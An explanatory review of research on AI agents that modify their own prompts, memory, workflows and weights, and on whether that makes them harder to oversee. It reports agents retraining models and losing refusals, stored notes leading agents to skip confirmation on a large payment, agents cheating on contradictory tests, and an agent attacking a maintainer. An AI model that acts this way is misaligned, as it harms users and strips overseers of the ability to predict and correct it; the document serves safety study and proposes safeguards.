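Agents were more likely to propose retraining a model if they had access to its weights and to training tools, and less likely if there was a clear way to fix the application's own code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. Irregular also showed that retraining by an agent could make the model lose a learned tendency to refuse certain requests, which affected every service that used the model.

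The agent's decision is weak evidence that it had goals of its own. The user supplied the goal, and retraining is a normal way for engineers to improve a model's output. The agent did choose the method, and it changed itself as a side effect.

The agent also behaved differently from those Omohundro described, which would be careful about any change that could affect their goals. It more closely resembles the "ignorant" agent defined by Everitt and colleagues, which ignores how a change to itself will affect its later decisions. Alternatively, it may have considered those effects and decided that learning a query language was harmless. The experiment tested whether the agent would choose to retrain the model, so it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

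### Editing weights without training

Systems that update their own weights, such as the one in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), usually leave a training algorithm to choose the new values. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removes the training step and asks models to choose the values themselves.

The experiment used four sizes of one open model, Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each session began with a report of the model's results on a set of maths problems. The model could then write code to read and change its weights, answer practice problems with and without the change, and inspect its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each word or part of a word as it reads and writes. It could run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times.

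The software blocked all training algorithms. It also prevented the model from editing its input and output layers, or multiplying a whole block of weights by one number, which would have had much the same effect as changing the setting that controls how random its answers are.

One tool let the model weaken a specific influence on its hidden states. If $W$ is a block of weights that adds to the hidden state, and $u$ is a direction of length 1, the edited block is

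$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^\top W$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction to remove. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers and $W$ was about to add (4, 3) to it. With $u = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the edited block would add (3, 3) instead. If answers that go wrong tend to push the first number up, this edit would reduce that push and leave the second number alone.

The largest model's best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it hadn't seen. It answered each problem eight times, so this is about 260 more correct answers out of 3,920. At least part of the improvement came from finishing more of its answers. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space.

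This result came from the last of eight sessions in which the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. Each session started again from the original weights, so the best edit didn't build on the earlier ones. The study therefore shows a model improving its own weights, but not accumulating improvements across sessions.

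In another experiment, the researchers overwrote a small part of a copy of the model with random numbers, and the copy could no longer solve any of the maths problems. The undamaged model found the fault and repaired the copy enough for it to solve 33% of them. The repair also worked on image tasks that the model hadn't used to develop it, where the copy recovered 83% of its original accuracy. Because the model doing the repair was intact, this is closer to repairing another model than to self-repair.

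The smaller models failed. The 2-billion model made no edit, the 4-billion model withdrew edits that had stopped it from solving anything, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That seems plausible, but each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, whereas the largest had at least ten.

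Researchers again set the goal, which was to find an edit that reduced a particular kind of failure without lowering accuracy, and to make no edit if none worked. When the model withdrew, it was applying the researchers' standard. But it also had tools that the models rewriting their prompts lacked, including a test that compared the original and edited versions on the same problems and reported a margin of error. Access to such tests may explain some of the difference between a model that stops and one that continues.

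### Standards of their own or habits from training

Claude Opus is the best evidence that a model's revisions can express its own standards. It stopped under all three instructions and rejected most of its own drafts. In one run, it tested its prompt in 19 situations and reported that it couldn't find a change that would improve its behaviour. A model that examines its prompt and decides to leave it alone at least behaves like someone who is satisfied with a desire in Frankfurt's sense. The standard also led the model to discard work it had already done.

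All six models started with an empty prompt and the same tools, but they settled on different ideas of a better version of themselves. When they tried to be happier, the Claude models mostly wrote about curiosity and honesty, and GPT-4o wrote about contentment and play. These differences can support the view that the instructions alone did not determine the result, since the models should otherwise have been more alike.

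The other explanation is that training had already given the models these tendencies, and the experiment only revealed them. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, without letting them revise anything, and compared the answers with the prompts they had written for themselves. Similarity was the number of values that appeared in both texts divided by the number that appeared in either. If one text mentioned honesty, care and clarity, and the other mentioned honesty, clarity and humour, they would score 2/4, or 0.5. Each model's prompts were closer to its own answers than to those of the other models, though only by 0.03 to 0.17. The models therefore seem to have written down values they already had. They may also have been following instructions from the companies that provide them, which Stroganov couldn't see or remove.

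The experiment by Liang and colleagues fits this explanation too. When agents could edit their values, both groups moved towards how the model behaves when it is given none. The openness group's lead over the group without values fell from 21,707 points to 4,867, and the conservation group's deficit fell from 38,676 to 15,524.

Some models also wrote down standards that they didn't follow. By the twentieth round of one attempt to be happier, GPT-5.1's prompt included the line "You are not here to optimize yourself". The model had spent all 20 rounds optimizing itself and still hadn't declared itself finished. The line looks like what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, but it had no visible effect on what the model did.

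The models' explanations don't settle the matter either. When Claude Opus tested a draft prompt on a copy of itself, the copy complained that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times in the prompt. The tester replied that the word didn't appear at all, and the copy admitted that it had made this up. A model can evidently give a convincing reason for changing itself that has no basis in its prompt. But the copy withdrew its criticism when corrected, as someone with a real standard would.

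Both sides can agree that these tendencies came from training, just as many of a person's standards come from their upbringing. They disagree about whether a model uses a standard to judge its changes or just repeats a pattern that looks like judgement. For GPT-4o, a habit of elaborating seems the better explanation, because the model kept making changes without any sign that they helped. Claude is harder to classify, because a model could stop early either from judging its drafts carefully or from having learned to prefer short prompts.

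### An experiment that could separate them

Stroganov suggests testing whether a prompt written by one model can improve another. The models could also swap prompts and keep revising. Claude would receive GPT-4o's prompt from round 100, and GPT-4o would receive one that Claude considered finished. If GPT-4o then stopped revising, Claude's text would be the cause. If GPT-4o started replacing adjectives again, the tendency would probably come from its weights or from hidden instructions from its provider.

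This would show where the tendency is but not whether it is a standard or a habit. Stroganov also proposes fine-tuning models to find out why some stop. That would confirm that training matters, which neither side denies. A more informative experiment would give a model a habit and then show it evidence that the habit isn't working.

Researchers could take two copies of an open model, which they can run without a provider's hidden instructions. They would train one to keep revising and the other to stop early, using unrelated material such as essays. Each copy would then revise its own prompt and receive reliable test results on whatever it had listed as its goal for improvement. Some runs would use tasks on which changing the prompt helps, and others would use tasks on which it makes no difference.

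| Trained habit | What the tests show | If habit decides | If a standard decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep revising | Changes help | Continues | Continues |
| Keep revising | Changes make no difference | Continues | Stops |
| Stop early | Changes help | Stops | Continues |
| Stop early | Changes make no difference | Stops | Stops |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. GPT-4o's long run looks like the second row, but GPT-4o never had evidence that its changes were having no effect. In 531 test conversations while trying to be better, it never asked two versions of its prompt the same question in the same round. It might have stopped if someone had shown it that evidence.

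A model that followed the evidence would be applying a standard, but it might be unable to question that standard if it came from training. To test for this, researchers could train a model to approve of a value and then show it that the value conflicts with something else it approves of. For example, a model trained to favour very short answers might read conversations in which short answers misled people about their medicines. If it removed the value from its prompt, gave longer answers afterwards, and did the same when the researchers worded the request differently, it would have shown that it could reject something it was trained to accept.

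The loop built by Liang and colleagues could provide a similar test with few changes. On the polygon task, bold changes usually improved results. On another task, writing a program to play the game 2048, the openness and conservation groups did about equally well. Researchers could let agents edit their values on that task and on one where caution scored best. Agents that always drifted back to the model's usual approach would show a habit, and agents that adopted whatever scored best would be using the score as their standard. If some agents kept a value that lowered their scores, even after seeing a fair comparison of results with and without it, that would be better evidence that they had a standard of their own than anything in the four studies.

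## Whether self-revision makes a system harder to control

We can ask whether a language model's changes to itself make it less safe without knowing whether it has standards of its own. Tallam argues that the risk arises whenever a system can change the internal conditions that shape its later actions faster than people can observe those changes, and that this doesn't depend on strong claims about agency, deception or consciousness. A database that tunes itself could therefore pose this risk even if it isn't an agent. A chess program with fixed code doesn't pose it, whether or not it is an agent.

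Tallam argues that people can't safely govern a self-modifying system by checking only the parts that are easy to see if other parts have more influence on its behaviour. For example, someone who reads an agent's SOUL.md every week may learn little if the agent's memory mostly determines what it does. Tallam doesn't conclude that self-modifying systems are uncontrollable.

Self-revision could affect each part of controllability differently. For example, it might make a system's behaviour harder to predict from tests but easier to correct.

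### Whether earlier tests still predict behaviour

Testing the refund system on launch day gives an accurate result, but one good review makes it out of date. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in the safety of AI agents. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of model calls that produces its answers).

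In one experiment, researchers had a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and store in memory the strategies that had helped. They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 of them (99.4%) without the stored strategies and 87 (54.4%) with them. The rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The requests that were neither refused nor successful presumably produced irrelevant or incomplete code.

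Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the software problems rose from 46% to 60%, so anyone who monitored only its work would have seen an improvement.

Changes to a workflow had a similar effect. An automatic search ran for 20 rounds to find the arrangement of model calls that scored best on programming tasks. The resulting workflow made three separate attempts at each problem, then chose between them. The last step of this harmless-looking workflow tended to choose the most detailed answer. Given a request for malware, it selected a program that actually contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

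| What changed | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 11.9% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% |

Shao and colleagues studied changes to a model's weights using Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and trains itself to solve them. They tested two models every ten steps during 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually, although the training material the researchers examined contained nothing harmful. After another agent trained itself to operate a computer, it stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

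The tool experiments are harder to interpret. In 25 cases, an agent did a harmless task that might lead it to build a tool, followed by a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent then used the tool on medical records, leaving in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. These results show that agents reuse tools carelessly, but they don't show how much of the danger comes from self-revision, because the reported rates don't include a comparison with agents that wrote a new tool for the second task.

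A decline can also be sudden, with no warning from earlier tests. In a simulation of customer service, an agent's behaviour was stable across five checks in the first 50 rounds, then became much less safe by round 60. Between those last two checks, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each check, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

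### What else could explain the decline

In the experiment with stored strategies, the agent's instructions changed along with its memory. The original instructions told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. The later version was much longer and also told it to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. Either the added instruction or the extra length could have made the model less likely to refuse.

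In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They created 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with six invented past interactions in which a bad policy had usually earned a good rating. In one run, the model judging the decisions rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's inappropriate in 39 cases and GPT-5's in 14. None of the models made inappropriate decisions without the memories. However, the instructions in the customer service cases named the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment shows that a biased memory can mislead a model, but not how often agents would form such memories on their own.

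Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether longer instructions could explain the effect. Their agents stored lessons from harmless tasks and retrieved three of them at each step of a new task. For comparison, the researchers removed the lessons and added the same amount of descriptive text to the general instructions. The table shows how often each model went along with harmful requests on a test of web browsing:

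| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length evidently explains very little of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think the lessons cover how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them. This would explain why harmless lessons do damage, and why retrieving more of them increased it.

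Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than less caution. On a test of household tasks, the researchers examined cases where stored lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18% to 39% of these, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly corrected formatting errors that previously stopped the agent from completing a harmful task it was already willing to do.

### Notes from harmless chores

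In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied notes that agents had written themselves. A user asked an agent to do a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told it to stop asking for confirmation. The agent then saved a note about the user. In a new session, the researchers gave the agent a simulated task with much higher stakes and a hidden reason to check with the user first.

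One task was to apply settings for a month-end payment run that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem in all ten runs without its note and applied the settings in all ten runs with the note.

The researchers also tried giving agents the original conversation instead of the note. Across 200 tasks, half of them about coding and half about everyday life, the agents acted without checking at these average rates:

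| Model | No memory | Original conversation | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

For four of the five models, the agent's own note did more harm than the conversation it came from. The agents tended to turn a request about one chore into a general rule. Sonnet 4.6, for example, wrote in one note that the user doesn't want to confirm actions, and ended it with "Just proceed."

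The newer model in each pair was less affected here, but the opposite happened in a test of cheating, so a more capable model is not always more predictable. The agents first spent ten sessions legitimately updating outdated tests for programs that worked correctly. They then faced programming problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs with its notes from the earlier sessions, compared with 29% without them. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 percentage points, and Fable 5's by 1.

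The researchers scripted the chores and chose later tasks to which the notes shouldn't apply, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they show that testing an agent with an empty memory can be a very poor way to predict how it will behave after one harmless conversation.

### How easily people can notice a change

Tallam divides a self-modifying agent into five layers and estimates how difficult each one is to govern:

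| Layer | How people can check it | Governance load |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | By testing behaviour | 0.07 |
| Later training in values and refusals | By testing behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-description | By reading and comparing versions | 0.02 |
| Memory | By reading it, though its influence is unclear | 0.61 |
| Changes to weights while in use | By testing behaviour and keeping saved copies | 0.90 |

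The governance load of a layer is

$$g = \frac{\mu \, c \, (1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects the rest of the system, $r$ is how easily people can reverse a change, and $o$ is how easily they can observe one. Each is a number between 0 and 1. The small constant $\varepsilon$, here 0.05, prevents division by zero. For memory, Tallam uses $\mu = 0.70$, $c = 0.80$, $r = 0.35$ and $o = 0.55$:

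$$g = \frac{0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.65}{0.55 + 0.05} \approx 0.61$$

These inputs are illustrative rather than measured, so the exact scores mean little. The formula is more useful for seeing what would make a layer easier to govern. If an owner kept reliable backups of the memory and $r$ rose to 0.95, the load would fall to about 0.05, even though the memory changed just as often. Similarly, the self-description scores low because people can easily read and restore it, even though it changes more often than any other layer in Tallam's example.

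A person who can read a change may still misjudge its effect. In *The Memory Trap*, a model compared 599 notes with the requests behind them and rated 93% as broader than the request. Approving only the narrow-looking notes would have prevented little of the harm. On the five-level scale the model used, agents with notes in the three narrowest levels still acted unsafely 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest level.

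A file's text also doesn't show who wrote it. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, wrote that an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had published an attack on Shambaugh after the project rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator later shared its SOUL.md, which contained some combative instructions. Shambaugh's posts don't establish whether the operator or the agent wrote those lines. An edit history that recorded the author of each change could have shown this.

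### Whether restoring a file restores the behaviour

Tallam ran a small experiment to test whether restoring an agent's self-description alone can reverse a change. The agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini, started with a self-description containing instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to give quick, decisive answers, and let the agent build a memory during conversations with users who wanted speed. Tallam then restored the original self-description but kept the memory.

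The agent answered five questions in each condition, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. Another model scored how decisive and free of caveats its answers were, from 1 to 7, and how well they matched the current self-description:

| Condition | Decisive style | Match with self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original self-description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| New self-description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
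| New self-description and memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original self-description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The style score had risen by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the restoration:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

So about 68% of the shift survived. Someone who checked only the self-description would have thought that the agent was back to normal.

The experiment used only five questions and one family of models, and Tallam calls it preliminary. The 68% also depends on the choice of measure. By the same calculation, about 65% of the increase in the agent's bias towards action and about 94% of the drop in thoroughness remained.

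During the conversations, users also told the agent directly that their team cared more about speed than completeness, and asked it to remember this. An agent that kept its original self-description throughout might have stored the same requests and become just as decisive. Tallam didn't test this, so the experiment doesn't show that the edited self-description left a lasting trace in memory. It does show that restoring one file doesn't remove the influence of other files.

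A full rollback avoids this problem. If an owner restores the weights, code, memory and every other part of the persistent state to an earlier version, the system will respond to any given input with the same probabilities as it did then. But a rollback can't undo emails or payments the agent has already sent, and it doesn't prevent the same change from happening again. The customer service agent that learned to give refunds might learn to do so again after the next high rating.

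A full rollback also removes useful changes. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), switching off an agent's memory eliminated errors caused by misleading memories or by using memories where they didn't belong, but accuracy on tasks that depended on knowing the user fell to 1%. An owner who has relied on an agent for a year may be reluctant to erase everything it has learned to remove one bad note.

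### What readable state makes easier

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents built on language models could be safer than other kinds of AI agent. These agents store their goals, beliefs and plans largely as ordinary text, so people can read and change them. If an agent plans something harmful, its owner may be able to find the plan and delete it, which nobody can do with a goal that exists only as a pattern in billions of weights.

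An experiment in *The Memory Curse* (2026) supports part of this argument. Language models played a game that rewards trust and could see a record of the last 80 rounds. Many cooperated less when the record contained a lot of betrayals. When the researchers replaced most of the record with the same number of invented rounds in which both players cooperated, cooperation recovered significantly in most models. It recovered more when fewer real rounds remained. People can therefore sometimes reverse a change in behaviour by editing text, without retraining the model.

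Editing can also make an agent safer. When Zhao and colleagues added records of refusals to an agent's memory, it went along with fewer harmful requests, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks.

The argument works best for agents whose important state is text and whose behaviour follows predictably from that text. *The Memory Trap* casts doubt on the second condition, since even narrow notes had broad effects. Readable memory seems to make problems easier to correct once someone has found them, but much harder to predict.

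Systems that never change can also be unsafe. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested on web browsing went along with 17% to 65% of the harmful requests before they had stored any lessons. In *PersistBench* (2026), models were too eager to agree with users about 30% of the time with memory switched off, though the judge could see the memories the models lacked, which may have inflated this figure. A frozen model is also hard to correct if people find a fault that they can't fix by changing its instructions.

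These failures show that a system can be both unsafe and predictable. If a frozen model complies with 65% of harmful requests in a representative test, its developers know roughly what to expect and can decide not to release it. If self-revision raises an agent's compliance rate from 17% to 22% after release, the agent is still safer than that model, but its pre-release test no longer describes it accurately.

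### Continued training without losing safety

Changes to weights are the hardest to read, but researchers have found ways to limit the damage that further training does to safety. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting in *Unforgotten Safety*. They trained the model LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on school maths problems. Afterwards, it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests on average across three tests.

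The most reliable of the methods they tried, called dark experience replay, keeps a small store of safety examples and mixes them into the new training. It also stores the scores $z$ that the safe model gave to each possible next word or part of a word. The new training then minimises

$$\text{error on the new task} + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\right]$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's current set of scores for a stored example $x$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight to give to staying close to the old ones. If the model starts to drift away from refusing a stored request, the second term grows and the training pulls it back.

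With 250 stored examples, the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after the maths training. Its accuracy on maths was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary training. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the method kept the rate of compliance to 2.3%, but the model also refused 14.4% of requests that only sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, avoid the need for stored safety examples by filtering the new training data. They calculate how strongly each example would change the model's weights and leave out those with the largest effect. These are often questions that call for a very short answer, where the model would normally write a long one. In one comparison, they trained a Qwen model on 3,000 harmless examples. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of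 the time before training. This rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest effect, 12.7% with a random selection and 5.8% with examples in the middle of the range.

Both methods seem more promising than repairing the model afterwards. When Shao and colleagues gave one of their self-trained models extra safety training, its share of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

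However, both studies used training data that people had selected, not data a model had written for its own training. Most of the models were also small. These methods protect a self-revising system only if it has to use them. In the Irregular experiment, an agent with access to weights and training tools chose to retrain its own model, and an agent in that position could leave out the safety examples.

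### Approval, version histories and retesting

Shao and colleagues recommend many safeguards for agents that change themselves, including a permanent log of every change, saved versions that developers know to be safe, automatic tests before a change takes effect, and human review of any change to the agent's basic goals or safety rules. These proposals are sensible, but the study didn't test most of them.

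Requiring human approval makes the most sense for changes that a reviewer can recognise as dangerous, such as a line in SOUL.md that removes a safety rule. It makes less sense for memories, because notes that look narrow can do a lot of harm. Requiring approval before an irreversible action may work better, since a reviewer can judge a specific payment more easily than the future effects of a note. *The Memory Trap* suggests a version of this for actions that rely on remembered preferences, but doesn't test it. The scaffold would have to enforce the rule, because an agent may not ask for confirmation if its notes include an instruction not to.

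Simple warnings help, but only partly. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, its refusals of requests for malicious code rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Its success on software problems didn't change. A warning about unsafe software had a larger effect. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 68.5% of the outside code with hidden malicious parts that it considered adopting, up from 2.7%, though almost a third still got through.

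Version histories have better support, mainly because restoring a system's complete earlier state must restore its earlier behaviour. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), removing a memory that researchers designed to resemble a corrupted one also greatly reduced successful attacks. Tallam's experiment shows why the history has to cover everything, including files outside the main folder, such as OpenClaw's learned skills. The agent should also be unable to edit the history, because a system that resisted correction would have a reason to tamper with it.

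Retesting after each change replaces results that have gone out of date. Shao and colleagues tested repeatedly and found both the gradual decline during self-training and the sudden one in customer service, so this approach can work. Tallam recommends reviewing a system as often as its deepest changeable layer changes, and comparing it with its original behaviour, not just its last version. Otherwise, many small changes could each pass review without anyone noticing how much the system had changed overall.

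Testers also need tasks to which the agent's lesson shouldn't apply, because an agent that has learned to skip confirmation for file deletions may still do perfectly well on file deletions. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a way to build these tests from pairs of tasks. The agent learns a skill from a task that involves something unsafe, then attempts a similar task that doesn't. If it repeats the unsafe step in the second task, the skill fails the test.

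Testers also need enough tasks to detect rare failures. Suppose a new skill makes an agent fail on 5% of a certain kind of request. A test with ten such requests would miss the problem 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), while a test with 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time. If the agent changes its skills every day, its owner would need to run at least 100 tests a day for each kind of failure they worry about.
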